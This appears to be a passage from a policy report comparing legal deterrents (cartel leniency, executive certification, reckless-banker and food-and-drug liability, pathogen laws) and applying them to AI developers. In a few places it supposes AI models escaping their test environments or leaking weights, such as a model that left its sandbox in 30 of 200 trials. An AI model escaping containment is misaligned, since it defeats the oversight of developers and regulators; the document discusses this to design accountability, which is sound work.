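Under the US Department of Justice's *Leniency Policy* (2022), a company automatically escapes prosecution if it reports a cartel before the department's Antitrust Division knows about it, is the first to qualify, cooperates fully, and did not lead the cartel or force others to join. Its directors and employees are also protected if they cooperate. If an investigation has already begun, the first company to confess can still qualify, but prosecutors decide whether to protect its staff. *The Antitrust Division's Corporate Leniency Policy*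 (1999), a speech by a department official, describes the offer as open to "only one conspirator per cartel." The other members still face fines, and their managers face prison.

Confessing can also reduce what a company owes in private lawsuits. Victims of a cartel can sue for three times their losses, but since 2004 a company that has received leniency and helps the victims with their case owes only its own share of the actual losses.

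Suppose a company expects to earn another $20 million from a cartel, and a conviction would cost it $100 million. If the authorities have a 10% chance of finding the cartel on their own, staying silent is worth $10 million on average. Now suppose the company also sees a 25% chance that another member will confess first. Its risk of conviction rises to 32.5%, and staying silent would lose it $12.5 million on average. It would do better to confess, even though it would give up the future profit. The other members can make the same calculation, so each has reason to fear that another will confess first, and a company that foresees this may never join.

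Werden and colleagues report that leniency applicants assisted the investigations behind more than 90% of cartel fines imposed since 1996. But Leslie Marx, Claudio Mezzetti and Robert Marshall (2015) estimated that 80–90% of applications came after the Justice Department had opened an investigation, so leniency seems to supply evidence more often than it gives prosecutors their first clue. It may also attract companies whose cartels are already failing, since they give up little by confessing.

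The reward must be predictable, because a company that doubts it will qualify has less reason to confess. In 2022 the division began requiring applicants to report promptly after discovering a violation. Hellings, Shulak and Tween (2023), in *Disconnect Between DOJ Antitrust Division Prosecutors and Criminal Antitrust Bar*, complain that this and other changes created uncertainty and affected what lawyers tell their clients, though lawyers who defend companies have an interest in easier terms.

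### Estimating how many cartels form

Researchers cannot directly measure whether leniency reduced the number of cartels, because they cannot count the undiscovered ones. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, therefore worked out how the number of discovered cartels should change if leniency works.

Suppose 100 cartels exist, ten new ones form each year, and the authorities uncover 10% of them, or ten a year. If leniency doubles the chance of discovery, they will uncover 20 in the first year. Fewer hidden cartels then remain, and discoveries drift back towards ten a year, because the authorities cannot keep finding more cartels than companies form. If discoveries fall to six a year while the chance of discovery stays high, companies must be forming fewer cartels.

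Miller applied a model of this kind to all the criminal charges that the Antitrust Division brought against cartels from 1985 to 2005. Discoveries jumped after the 1993 reform and later fell below their pre-reform level. That pattern fits the view that leniency both exposed existing cartels and discouraged new ones.

The main weakness is that Miller compared one country before and after one reform. Congress had raised the maximum company fine from $1 million to $10 million in 1990, and courts were imprisoning more price-fixers and for longer, which could also have deterred cartels. Discoveries would also have fallen if prosecutors had become worse at finding cartels. Steffen Brenner (2009) found no evidence that the European Commission's first leniency programme, introduced in 1996, made collusion harder. But the Commission substantially revised that programme in 2002, too late for Brenner's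 data to show much of the effect.

Researchers can see every cartel in a laboratory experiment. Jeroen Hinloopen and Adriaan Soetevent (2008) had participants play competing sellers who could agree on prices. When leniency was available, participants reported 97% of the cartels, and none lasted more than one round.

In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2012) found in an experiment that fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels but raised their prices. Participants reported partners who had cheated on the agreement, even though reporting was costly, and fear of this retaliation helped keep prices up. Leniency deterred more cartels from forming but made the surviving ones more stable. When the experimenters paid participants for reporting, prices fell to the competitive level.

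Nobody in these experiments could go to prison, so leniency can evidently work with fines alone, at least among people playing for modest sums. Real managers who confess also risk their careers and standing in the industry, which may make them slower to report.

### Prison in the United States and Britain

Price-fixing has been a crime in the United States since the Sherman Act of 1890, but for about 70 years nobody went to prison for it. The first to do so were hand-tool makers, each sentenced to 90 days in 1959. Congress raised the maximum sentence from one year to three in 1974 and to ten in 2004. Price-fixers who went to prison received 20 months on average in 2000–2009 and 19 months in 2010–2018, according to the OECD. Prosecutors charged 118 individuals in 2015–2016 and 55 in 2017–2018.

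Britain tried to copy this success. The Enterprise Act 2002 created a cartel offence for individuals, which took effect in June 2003 and carried up to five years in prison. The government had argued that fines on companies were not enough and that managers would think harder if they faced prison.

Britain's first convictions came in 2008, when three men pleaded guilty to running a worldwide cartel in marine hose, which tankers use to load and unload oil. They received prison sentences of between 20 months and two and a half years. But they had already pleaded guilty in the United States, so the case is weak evidence that Britain could have convicted them on its own.

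Prosecutors next tried four current and former British Airways executives over surcharges on passenger fares. Virgin Atlantic had reported the alleged cartel in return for immunity. After the trial began, Virgin Atlantic produced a large volume of e-mails that the defence should have seen earlier. The Office of Fair Trading, then the competition regulator, had to abandon the case in May 2010. WilmerHale's *UK Businessman Pleads Guilty to UK Criminal Cartel Offence* notes that some of the e-mails might have helped clear the defendants. The regulator accepted its share of the blame, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *UK charge towards more cartel prosecutions* (2012).

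A third case involved steel water tanks. One managing director pleaded guilty and testified for the prosecution. The judge said that people who join cartels "must expect prison sentences", but cut the director's sentence from two years to six months for cooperating and suspended it. His two co-defendants did not dispute the agreement but denied that they had been dishonest, which the 2002 law required prosecutors to prove. The defence told the jury that the men were trying to save their businesses and avoid redundancies, not to make obscene profits, according to CMS Law-Now's *Businessmen acquitted of cartel offence* (2015). The jury acquitted both men after two and a half hours.

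By then, Parliament had removed the dishonesty requirement for conduct from 1 April 2014 onwards and added defences, for example for people who act openly. The old requirement had also stopped many cases from reaching court. In *Stephen Blake on the UK steel tanks criminal cartel case*, Blake says that the difficulty of proving dishonesty was a factor in a significant share of decisions to drop investigations. He was then responsible for criminal cartel cases at the Competition and Markets Authority, the successor to the Office of Fair Trading.

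The reform did not lead to many prosecutions. In almost two decades after the offence took effect, prosecutors charged only 11 people. Five pleaded guilty, two of whom received suspended sentences, and no jury convicted anyone.

### What a rarely used prison threat is worth

A British manager who looked at this record might put his chance of conviction at one in a hundred. Even if he thought a conviction would bring a two-year sentence, his expected prison time would be about a week. If American prosecutors catch a quarter of cartels and everyone they catch serves 20 months, the expected prison time there is five months. That is an upper limit, since some participants receive leniency or avoid prison, but it is still about 20 times the British figure.

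Other countries have also passed severe laws and seldom used them. Canada sentenced only 11 individuals for cartel offences between 1998 and 2008 and sent two of them to jail. In 2009 it raised the maximum term from five years to 14. Australia made cartel conduct a crime in 2009 but took almost eight years to obtain its first conviction, of a company. University of Melbourne researchers surveyed Australian business people and found that the law could not deter as intended because too few of them knew it or thought detection likely.

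Juries may be part of the reason. A 2014 University of East Anglia survey of people in Britain, Germany, Italy and the United States found that they disapproved of price-fixing and supported fines, but were less supportive of prison. A jury that sees a defendant as a decent employer under pressure may look for a reason to acquit. An AI executive who says he cut a safety check to keep his company alive could appeal to a jury's sympathy in the same way, especially if nobody was hurt.

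The threat of prison can have some effect even when it is unused, if lawyers take it seriously. But it can also make cartels harder to detect. Blake says that without guaranteed immunity, the British offence would almost certainly discourage companies from reporting cartels, because they would expose their own staff to prosecution. The law therefore lets the regulator promise in advance not to prosecute employees of the first company to report, if they cooperate.

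### Separating prison from leniency

The OECD concludes that there is no systematic empirical evidence that criminal sanctions on individuals deter cartels. American enforcers, however, believe that prison deters cartels in a way fines cannot. Werden and colleagues say prosecutors and defence lawyers see almost daily that defendants would pay whatever they had to to stay out of prison. But these defendants have already been caught, and may never have thought about prison when they joined the cartel. Some international cartels have reportedly left the United States out of their agreements to avoid criminal sanctions, though they might also have been avoiding its triple damages.

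Miller's study does not isolate the effect of prison, because the 1993 reform changed leniency while the maximum prison term stayed at three years. His results are evidence about leniency in a country that already imprisoned price-fixers. The experiments tested the effect of leniency without prison. To isolate the effect of prison, researchers would need to compare similar countries with similar fines and leniency, only some of which regularly jailed offenders.

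Robert Lande and Joshua Davis (2011) tried to compare the deterrent effects of prison and private lawsuits by expressing both in dollars. They valued a year in prison at $2 million, a figure they considered too high. They concluded that the $5.6–7.0 billion that victims recovered in 13 cartel cases deterred at least as much as all the Antitrust Division's criminal penalties over the same period.

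Werden and colleagues reply that some defendants have spent more than $2 million on lawyers just to try to avoid prison. Their better argument is that a cartel needs several people to carry it out, so a single manager who refuses to attend the meetings may prevent it, even if it would profit every company involved. They also point out that private lawsuits depend heavily on evidence from criminal investigations, so the two effects cannot simply be added up and compared.

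Prison probably makes leniency programs more effective, because immunity is worth more to a manager who would otherwise go to jail. This seems the most plausible explanation of how prison helps fight cartels in the United States, but it rests on reasoning about incentives. Nobody has tested it by comparing the United States with a system that has equally generous leniency and no prison.

### Whether leniency could work for AI developers

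Every cartel includes at least two companies, and each can gain by betraying the others. Most safety violations at an AI developer would involve only that company, so no other company could report it first, but its own employees might. The US Department of Justice's *Leniency Policy for Individuals* already lets people who took part in a cartel seek leniency separately from their employer. If a security chief and two engineers helped hide a leak of model weights from regulators, and the law protected only the first to report it, each would have a reason to confess before the others.

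Immunity works only on people who have committed a crime. An engineer who only watched the cover-up doesn't need it, and may own shares that would lose much of their value if he reported what he saw. To come forward, he would need protection from dismissal and perhaps a large payment, as the experiments with rewards suggest.

A confession also has to come with evidence, which a developer's logs and internal messages could supply. But the British Airways trial collapsed because the confessing company had failed to hand over evidence, so investigators would need to search a developer's records themselves. Jurors may distrust a witness who has escaped punishment by accusing colleagues.

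Rewards for confessing can work only if the offence is clear enough for people to know they have committed it. American prosecutors do not have to show that a price-fixing agreement harmed anyone, and managers who make one usually know it is illegal. Adequate security is not as clearly defined, so lawyers might advise a developer to stay silent because a confession would create the case against it. Someone who falsifies a required test, or hides a leak that the law requires him to report, has far less reason to doubt that he has committed an offence. The Antitrust Division's leniency policy covers only cartel crimes, so the government would need to promise similar leniency for AI offences. Honest mistakes are a separate problem, for which aviation has long relied on protected reporting.

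Finally, a developer must believe that somebody might expose it if it keeps quiet. Blake warns that companies will keep confessing only if they see a significant risk of being found out anyway. Two of Anthropic's three victims had noticed nothing, so a developer might reasonably expect to get away with keeping quiet unless inspectors read its logs or an employee talked.

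## Executives made personally answerable in finance, medicines and food

An executive at an AI developer could do great damage without conspiring with anyone, for example by signing a safety report he has not checked or approving a launch over an engineer's objections. Governments have tried three ways of holding senior people responsible for such failures. American law makes executives certify their company's accounts. British law punishes senior bankers whose recklessness causes a bank to fail. American courts convict food and drug executives of violations they had the power to prevent, whether or not they knew about them.

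### Signing the accounts

After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company must now certify in writing, with each quarterly and annual report, that the report fairly presents the company's finances. According to Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021), an executive who signs knowing that the report does not meet this standard faces up to ten years in prison, or up to 20 if he does so wilfully. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also bring civil cases, including for negligence, over a similar certificate under another section of the Act.

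Richard Scrushy, the founder of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation clinics that had overstated its earnings by $2.7 billion, was the first chief executive to face the criminal charge. Weston Smith, a former finance chief who had signed the company's false accounts two weeks after the Act became law, testified against him. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Finance Chief Says Scrushy Intimidated* reports that Smith said he had planned to quit because the new prison terms worried him, but Scrushy talked him into signing by promising to end the fraud. Another executive, William Owens, had spent a couple of hours in Smith's car making the same case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *HealthSouth’s Alleged Coverup Detailed*. Owens told him that the plan would let them fix the accounts without anybody getting hurt.

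The law was meant to stop people like Smith. He knew about the penalty, thought it applied to him and nearly resigned over it, but two colleagues changed his mind within days. Seven months later he became the first of 15 HealthSouth executives to plead guilty. Prosecutors said he was also the first to tell the government about the fraud, but *Former HealthSouth CFO Gets 27 Months* reports that the judge gave him the heaviest sentence in the case up to then. By contrast, a cartel member who confessed first could have escaped prosecution altogether.

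All five of HealthSouth's former finance chiefs testified against Scrushy. The jury deliberated for 21 days and acquitted him of all 36 counts, according to CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted*. But in 2009 a judge in a civil case held him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion.

Even with the signature, the prosecutors' main problem was proving that Scrushy knew the accounts were false. If prosecutors can prove that, they can usually convict an executive of fraud anyway. A lawyer quoted in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* thought that a certification charge would only have added one more guilty count in a case like that of Bernard Ebbers, the WorldCom chief executive convicted of fraud.

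### How often the authorities use it

Madigan's *SOX* reported that only a handful of cases under the Act had reached court four years after it passed. A total for criminal certification charges is hard to find, but some later prosecutions succeeded. Justia's *United States v. Wilson* (2018) describes an executive who received ten years for 21 offences, including wrongful certification. Cary Lee Peterson, who ran a very small listed company and invented millions of dollars of revenue, received 52 months for securities fraud and two false certifications, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey. Both men had committed other crimes that could have sent them to prison without the Act.

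Civil cases are rare too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025) counts fewer than two dozen SEC actions against chief executives and finance chiefs over their certificates between 2020 and 2024. The SEC brought 583 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2024 fiscal year alone. It has never brought a case solely for negligent certification, although the rule allows it. Most of the executives it pursued ran small companies. The law review article behind these figures, also titled *Unflexed Muscle* (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025), describes enforcement against the heads of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, as "nearly nonexistent".

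Large companies also protect the executives who sign the accounts by asking lower-level managers to certify their own parts, which the chief executive then relies on. This may improve the accounts because more people check them, but it also lets a chief executive say, often truthfully, that nobody told him anything was wrong. Treasury & Risk (2012) reports that Allison Frankel, a legal journalist, partly blamed these "subcertifications" for the small number of cases and the even smaller number of wins.

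### What happened to the accounts

Executives may take a signature seriously even if prosecutors seldom bring charges over it. To check, researchers compared how companies reported their profits before and after 2002.

Suppose a company is heading for a profit of $98 million and has led investors to expect $100 million. Its managers could assume that $2 million less in customer bills will go unpaid, which improves the accounts without changing the business. Researchers call this accrual-based earnings management. They could instead put off $2 million of maintenance, which is called real earnings management. The accounts would then be accurate, so the chief executive could sign them without fear, even if the delay harms the company.

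In *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007) looked for both practices in 8,157 American companies from 1987 to 2005. They estimated what each company's accounting adjustments should have been, given its industry, sales and equipment, and treated large differences from that estimate as a sign of manipulation. To detect real earnings management, they looked for unusual production costs, cash flows and spending on items such as research and advertising.

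Accrual manipulation rose until the scandals of 2000 and 2001 and then fell significantly. Real manipulation had been declining but increased after the Act. Companies that only just met an earnings target, and so had the most obvious motive to cheat, also switched from accrual to real manipulation. The switch was probably easy, since 80% of managers in an earlier survey said they would cut research, advertising or maintenance spending to meet a target.

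Cohen, Dey and Lys warn that the cause of the fall in accrual manipulation "cannot be inferred" from comparing the years before and after the Act. The scandals had made investors and auditors more vigilant, and executives had seen the government prosecute their peers. The Act also changed many other rules at the same time, so even if it caused the fall, the certification requirement might have contributed little. Gerald Lobo and Jian Zhou (2006) studied certification more specifically and found that companies reported their earnings more cautiously afterwards, but they had much the same difficulty separating its effect from those of other changes at the time.

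The switch itself is also less certain than it first appeared. *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?* (Pincus, Wu and Hwang, 2020) supported many of the original conclusions but found that the trends depended on some choices of method. It also found that companies substituted one practice for the other less after the Act than before. If the switch did happen, it probably harmed companies, since *The Economic Effects of Earnings Management Pre- and Post-SOX* links the increase in real manipulation to lower company values, which investors were slow to notice.

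An AI developer could respond in a similar way to a law that required its chief executive to certify the results of safety tests. The company might stop falsifying results but choose tests that its model was likely to pass. If the law required a certificate only before public release, the company might also keep a model for internal use, and the model could still escape.

### Reckless bankers in Britain

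Few senior bankers went to prison over the financial crisis of 2007–08. Rakoff (2014), a federal judge, noted that American prosecutors had not convicted a single high-level executive in connection with it, although they had convicted more than 800 people after the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s. According to Kingsley Napley (2014), Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, said a new criminal law was necessary because the bankers involved "got away with it".

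Parliament created that offence in section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013*, which took effect on 7 March 2016. It applies to senior managers of banks, building societies and some investment firms. To be guilty, a manager must have taken or agreed to a decision, or failed to take steps to prevent it, while aware that it might cause the institution to fail. The manager's conduct must also have fallen far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position, and the decision must have caused the failure. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison, according to 2 Hare Court's *Prosecuting bankers under the banking reform act 2013*.

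Lawyers doubted from the start that prosecutors could make much use of the offence. City AM's *Jail bankers for failure?* (2016) called it an unworkable "paper tiger". Doyle, in *The Reckless Senior Banker*, was less dismissive, writing that it remained to be seen whether the law would hold reckless bankers accountable.

Prosecutors can do nothing until a bank fails, which seldom happens. They must then prove that one decision caused the failure, which is hard. The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, named six main factors in the near-collapse of Royal Bank of Scotland, including too little capital, too much short-term borrowing, the purchase of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO and the wider crisis. If the offence had existed at the time, an executive who had backed the purchase could have argued that the bank would have failed anyway.

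A banker deciding whether to gamble therefore has little to fear. Suppose a decision has a 2% chance of ruining the bank, and prosecutors would convict him in one such case out of ten. Even if a conviction brought the full seven years, his expected time in prison would be about five days. If the gamble succeeds, he has committed no offence under section 36 and may collect a large bonus. Researchers would find it very hard to measure whether the law has made bankers more careful, for the same reason that they cannot easily measure the effect of manslaughter laws.

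### Senior managers under civil rules

On the same day in 2016, Britain introduced a civil regime for senior managers in finance that does not depend on a bank failing. Regulators must approve people before they take senior posts and can hold them accountable for their conduct (Muscutt, 2016, *New offence of "Reckless management of a bank" comes into force*). Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it, the regulator can fine them or ban them from such work. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped this before the regime began, so the regulator must prove that they did not.

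The bank TSB's move to a new computer system in 2018 resembles the launch of a badly tested AI model. The new system malfunctioned, and many customers could not use their accounts. In 2023 the regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised the system's supplier. The regulator did not have to prove that he knew the system would malfunction, or that the bank nearly collapsed.

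The fine was modest for a bank executive and came five years after the event. A single case also cannot show that managers became more careful. But the statement of responsibilities makes it harder for anyone at a large company to say that a failure was somebody else's job. It also gives managers a reason to ask questions before a launch, because they know in advance which failures will be their responsibility.

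### Guilty because of their position

American food and drug law goes further. Counsel Stack's *Friedman v. Sebelius* explains that under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a court can convict an executive who had the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct a violation, even if he did not know about it. The offence is a misdemeanour, and a first conviction carries at most one year in prison.

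The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), which concerned the head of a company that had shipped mislabelled and adulterated drugs. It confirmed the rule in *United States v. Park* (1975), which concerned John Park, the president of a large supermarket chain, Acme Markets. Inspectors found rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse, warned Park, and found signs of them again when they returned. Park said he had delegated sanitation to subordinates he trusted. The court upheld his conviction but accepted that an executive who was powerless to prevent a violation would have a defence. Delegation therefore protects a food executive much less than subcertification protects someone who signs accounts.

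For decades the penalties were small. Park paid $250, and Dotterweich received a $500 fine and 60 days' probation, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. But Jack and Peter DeCoster, the father and son who ran the Iowa company Quality Egg, each received three months in prison and a $100,000 fine after its eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010 that may have sickened as many as 56,000 people. FDA Law Blog's *Quality Egg and Jail Time for a Park Doctrine Prosecution* (2015) reports that prosecutors accused the company of bribing a public official and selling food under misleading labels. The two men pleaded guilty only to introducing adulterated eggs into interstate commerce.

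In *United States v. Austin DeCoster* (2016), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit upheld the prison sentences by two votes to one. The judges disagreed about how much fault the doctrine requires. Legal Newsline reports that Judge Raymond Gruender, who voted to uphold the sentences, thought prosecutors must show negligence. Judge C. Arlen Beam dissented because he saw no proof of either negligence or a guilty mind. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

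In the other well-known modern case, losing the right to work in an industry mattered more than prison. In 2007 Purdue, the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty to fraudulently marketing the drug as less addictive than other painkillers, as part of a $600 million settlement. Three of its executives pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour without admitting that they had known of the fraud, according to the National Law Review. They avoided prison, but the health department excluded them from federal health programmes for 12 years. Exclusion can make work in the industry almost impossible to find because it also affects any company that employs the person, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. In 2012 an appeals court accepted that the department could exclude the executives but found the 12-year term arbitrary and capricious, according to *D.C. Circuit Decides Case Involving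 Exclusion of Former Purdue Executives* (Fleder, 2012).

Nobody seems to have reliably measured whether the doctrine makes executives more careful. The two modern cases are discouraging. Purdue pleaded guilty to federal felonies again in 2020, over conduct between 2007 and 2017, so neither the settlement nor the convictions of its executives had kept it within the law. Jack DeCoster had a long record of violations, and one of his companies had agreed to pay $2 million over workplace safety in 1997. But famous offenders, like convicted thieves of trade secrets, are a biased sample because they leave out anyone who was deterred.

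### An AI executive's signature

Certification works best when an AI safety report contains specific factual claims. Suppose a chief executive certifies that a model left its test environment in three of 200 trials, when she knows it did so in 30. A prosecutor could compare the report with the logs and her messages to prove that she lied. If she certifies only that the model is "safe", she can say that she believed it, and some experts will probably agree with her. A law could also require her to certify which checks she made, so that she could not just collect signatures from her staff.

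Such a law would do little to stop executives from releasing dangerous models that they report honestly. If the chief executive discloses all 30 escapes and releases the model anyway, her certificate is still true. To punish that decision, a legislature would need something like the British offence, preferably without requiring that a disaster follow. It could punish an executive who approves a release while aware of a serious risk, if the decision falls far below the standard of care expected in the industry. But executives might then stop asking for written risk assessments.

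The food and drug doctrine suits precautions that the law can describe exactly, such as keeping certain tests off the internet. If federal law had required a sealed test environment and adopted this doctrine before the July break-in at Hugging Face, prosecutors would only have had to identify who at OpenAI had the authority to seal the environment. An executive with that authority gains nothing by staying ignorant and has a reason to pay for an independent check before the test begins.

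The penalties would probably have to be light, as they are for most strict liability crimes. A civil regime like Britain's could create much the same incentive by fining or banning the executive, and regulators would find it easier to use.

### Would careful people refuse the job?

Critics of personal liability argue that it drives careful people away from senior posts and leaves those posts to reckless or overconfident people. This is plausible, because overconfident people will underestimate their chance of prison and so be less put off by it, but there is little direct evidence either way.

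The evidence on Sarbanes-Oxley is somewhat reassuring. Many of the dire consequences predicted by the Act's critics did not happen, according to a review of more than 120 studies summarised by The D&O Diary (2014), though it was hard to show that the benefits exceeded the costs. The review covered the whole Act, not just its effect on who becomes an executive. Cunningham (2025) told Congress that the number of public companies had fallen by almost half since the Act, while the number of large private companies had grown sixfold. Some owners may have kept their companies private to avoid the rules, but private investment also became much easier to find, and the number of public companies was already falling before the Act passed in 2002.

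The reason someone leaves also matters. If Smith had resigned from HealthSouth instead of signing, the law would have driven away a finance chief, but by deterring him from fraud. His departure might also have alerted the auditors. An AI safety chief who resigned rather than sign a false report would be doing the public a similar service.

The objection is more serious when a law can punish someone who did nothing wrong. An offence that requires proof of lying poses little risk to a careful executive, but the food and drug doctrine poses more, because even a well-run company makes mistakes, and three months in prison would end many careers. Judge Gruender's requirement of negligence would protect her if she had taken reasonable steps, provided that jurors could tell what those were. They usually can when a warehouse is full of rodents, but if an AI agent found an unknown flaw in its test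 environment, they would have to rely on experts who may not agree.

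## Dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology

Dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology resemble hazardous AI models in that the harm people fear is rare, could be very large and might come from a single insider. That insider need not be senior, and could be a scientist with access to anthrax spores or an engineer who can copy a model. American law threatens insiders who misuse pathogens or nuclear technology with some of its longest prison sentences. Nobody has measured whether these sentences deter, but researchers have tried to measure how much the wider pathogen laws hinder legitimate science.

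### What American law forbids

Congress has made it a crime just to have certain pathogens without permission. Most of these offences concern select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that the government lists because they could severely threaten public health. Examples include Ebola virus, ricin and the bacterium that causes plague. Laboratories must register before holding select agents, and federal officials check the background of everyone who will handle them.

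The pathogen offences in this table come from *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* and the nuclear offence from *Prohibitions governing atomic weapons*, both in the U.S. Code.

| Conduct | State of mind | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Making, holding or transferring a pathogen or toxin for use as a weapon | Knowledge | Up to life |
| Holding a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies | Knowledge | Up to 10 years |
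| Holding a select agent as a "restricted person", for example after a serious conviction | Knowledge | Up to 10 years |
| Holding a select agent without registration | Knowledge | Up to 5 years |
| Transferring a select agent to an unregistered person | Knowledge, or reasonable cause to believe, that the recipient is unregistered | Up to 5 years |
| Making, acquiring or holding smallpox virus without government authority | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
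| Helping to develop, make, acquire or hold a nuclear weapon | Knowledge | 25 years to life |

Prosecutors can bring any of these charges before anyone is hurt, and usually without proving that the defendant planned an attack. This fits Shavell's argument for punishing dangerous acts directly, since no laboratory worker could pay for an epidemic. But none of the offences covers a worker who carelessly lets a pathogen escape. Only the transfer offence requires less than knowledge, and its maximum sentence is among the lowest. (One of the AI bills proposed in 2026 compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons.)

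Congress has sometimes defined these offences badly. In 2004 it identified the select agents by citing two sections of the health regulations, but the main list, which included ricin and Ebola virus, ended up in another section. In 2018 a federal judge dismissed a charge of unregistered possession against a Georgia man accused of having ricin, and Congress corrected the mistake the following year. The offence had apparently not covered many of the worst agents for about 14 years. This gap is not evidence about deterrence, because hardly anyone knew of it.

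### The prosecution of Thomas Butler

Thomas Butler was the head of infectious diseases at Texas Tech University's medical school. In April 2002 he collected plague samples from patients in Tanzania and brought cultures home for research. In January 2003 he reported that 30 vials were missing from his laboratory, and FBI agents came to question him within hours. He then said he had accidentally destroyed them. But at his trial he testified that he had no clear memory of doing so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doctor Is Sentenced Over Bioterror Scare*.

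The Fifth Circuit's *United States of America versus Thomas Campbell Butler, MD* (2005) adds that the university told Butler four days before his report that it was extending an investigation into his contracts with drug companies. Prosecutors first charged him with 15 counts, mostly about plague and lying to the FBI, and later added 54 about money.

The jury acquitted Butler of lying to the FBI, of illegally bringing plague into the United States, and of most of the other plague charges. It convicted him of 47 counts, 44 of which concerned his contracts. For some clinical studies, a company had paid the university $2,400 for each patient and secretly paid Butler the same amount. The other three counts concerned vials he had sent back to Tanzania. He had no export licence, had labelled the vials "laboratory materials", and had broken the rules on shipping hazardous goods.

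For these three counts, prosecutors had to prove that Butler acted wilfully. They showed that he had a document in his office stating that plague exports needed a permit, and that he had correctly shipped dangerous goods more than 30 times. His good record helped convict him because it suggested that he knew the rules. An AI engineer who had followed security procedures for years would similarly struggle to claim ignorance after breaking one.

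Butler received two years in prison. Malakoff (2004), in *Butler Gambles on Appeal*, reports that the judge cut seven years from a possible nine. Butler also retired, agreed to pay the university $250,000 and gave up his medical licence. For someone in his position, these losses may have been as frightening as prison.

Colleagues protested in an open letter, which the Federation of American Scientists lists among its records of the case. None of the convictions was for losing the vials or reporting them missing. But other scientists could see that a colleague had reported plague vials missing and gone to prison after investigators examined the rest of his work. An AI engineer who noticed an unexplained copy of some weights might hesitate to report it for fear of a similar investigation, especially if he had ever broken a minor rule.

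### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American media offices and two senators. The letters caused 22 cases of anthrax, five of them fatal, according to CIDRAP News' *NRC* (2011). The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's main biodefence laboratory who was authorised to work with anthrax. He killed himself in July 2008 as the FBI was preparing charges.

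When the Justice Department closed the case in 2010, it said Ivins had acted alone. No court tested the evidence. A committee of the National Academies (*Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011) concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, although the FBI also relied on other evidence.

If the FBI was right, the threat of life imprisonment under the biological weapons offence, in force since 1990, did not stop Ivins. But he may not have expected investigators to catch him. They took almost seven years to prepare charges and spent much of that time investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, to whom the government later paid a settlement worth $5.8 million. They also lacked a complete list of laboratories that held anthrax, because laboratories had needed to register only if they had sent or received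 select agents since April 1997 (Morse, 2015, *Pathogen Security*).

One attack also can't show that the threat of punishment fails in general. By the end of 2012, more than 13,000 people had approval to work with select agents, and there is no record of how many of them, if any, the threat deterred.

### The foot-and-mouth leak from Pirbright

In August 2007, cattle on a farm in Surrey, England, caught foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads quickly among livestock. The strain matched one used a few miles away at Pirbright, a site shared by a publicly funded research institute and Merial, a vaccine company. Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from damaged drains and that vehicles had carried contaminated mud off the site. They could not establish which laboratory had released the virus into the drains.

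No prosecution followed. People at the site had worried about the drains for years, but the organisations had not agreed who would pay for repairs. A court cannot convict two defendants just because one of them must have been responsible. The government department that licensed the work was also one of the institute's main customers, so a trial would have raised questions about the department's own conduct. If weights leaked from servers that a developer shared with a cloud company, prosecutors could have similar difficulty proving which company was responsible.

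Civil law did not fill the gap. In 2009 the High Court rejected claims by farmers whose animals had stayed healthy but who had lost money because of restrictions on moving livestock. The government's power over licences was more useful. When live virus entered Merial's drainage again in November 2007, apparently without escaping from the site, officials suspended the company's licence to work with it and did not need to prove anyone's state of mind. Still, the second failure came within four months of the first, under national scrutiny, so greater fear of punishment would probably not have prevented it.

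### He Jiankui's edited embryos

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. The court found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents and broken medical rules in pursuit of fame and profit.

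China's guidelines against implanting edited embryos carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors had to charge He Jiankui with practising medicine illegally, an offence normally used against unlicensed doctors. He probably did not expect prison when he described his work at an international conference, so his case is poor evidence that prison fails to deter scientists.

China then made implanting edited embryos a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison, effective March 2021. Other scientists did not rush to repeat He's experiment, but they had reasons besides the threat of prison. Researchers around the world condemned him within days of his announcement, and his university dismissed him almost a year before the court sentenced him.

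A scientist who wants credit for a forbidden experiment has to reveal it, so detection is almost as certain as it is for a developer that publishes model weights. But a clinic that sold embryo editing to rich parents would have strong reason to hide it, as would an engineer who sold stolen weights.

### What the pathogen laws cost research

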